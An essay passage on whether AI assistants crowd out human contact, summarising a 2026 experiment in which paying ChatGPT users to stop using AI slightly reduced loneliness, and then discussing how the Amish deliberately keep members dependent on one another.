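In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual method by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially.

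Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small change that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and they worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely. General well-being and mood did not change significantly.

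Participants knew whether they had given up AI and reported their own feelings, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing data.

About 8% of participants who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Another 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The experiment gives some support to the Anthropic employee who missed the small debts that colleagues used to owe one another. When people no longer need each other's help, they may spend less time together without intending to.

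None of these studies can show what would happen if people no longer needed each other. For example, the participants who gave up ChatGPT went back to friends who still had jobs and useful knowledge. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured in the whole population. On present evidence, AI may reduce human contact a little, and most people still prefer some human company.

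### Neighbours who choose to need each other

Members of a community can also choose to stay dependent on one another. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, decide which machines to allow based in large part on what each would do to the community. Many Amish districts forbid members to own cars, partly because people who cannot travel far spend more time with their neighbours. When a barn burns down, dozens of families come to rebuild it, and church funds take the place of commercial insurance. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years.

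A community without religious rules might find this much harder. Each member would be tempted to use AI in private, and neighbours may feel less needed when you ask them for help if they know you could have asked a machine. The Amish also keep their members partly through strong family pressure, and anyone who leaves after baptism may lose contact with relatives.

Amish independence also relies on other people's tolerance. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed their children to leave school after the eighth grade. The Amish also have to buy land at market prices. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where they have bid only against other people, expensive farmland has already pushed many families into workshops or to cheaper states.
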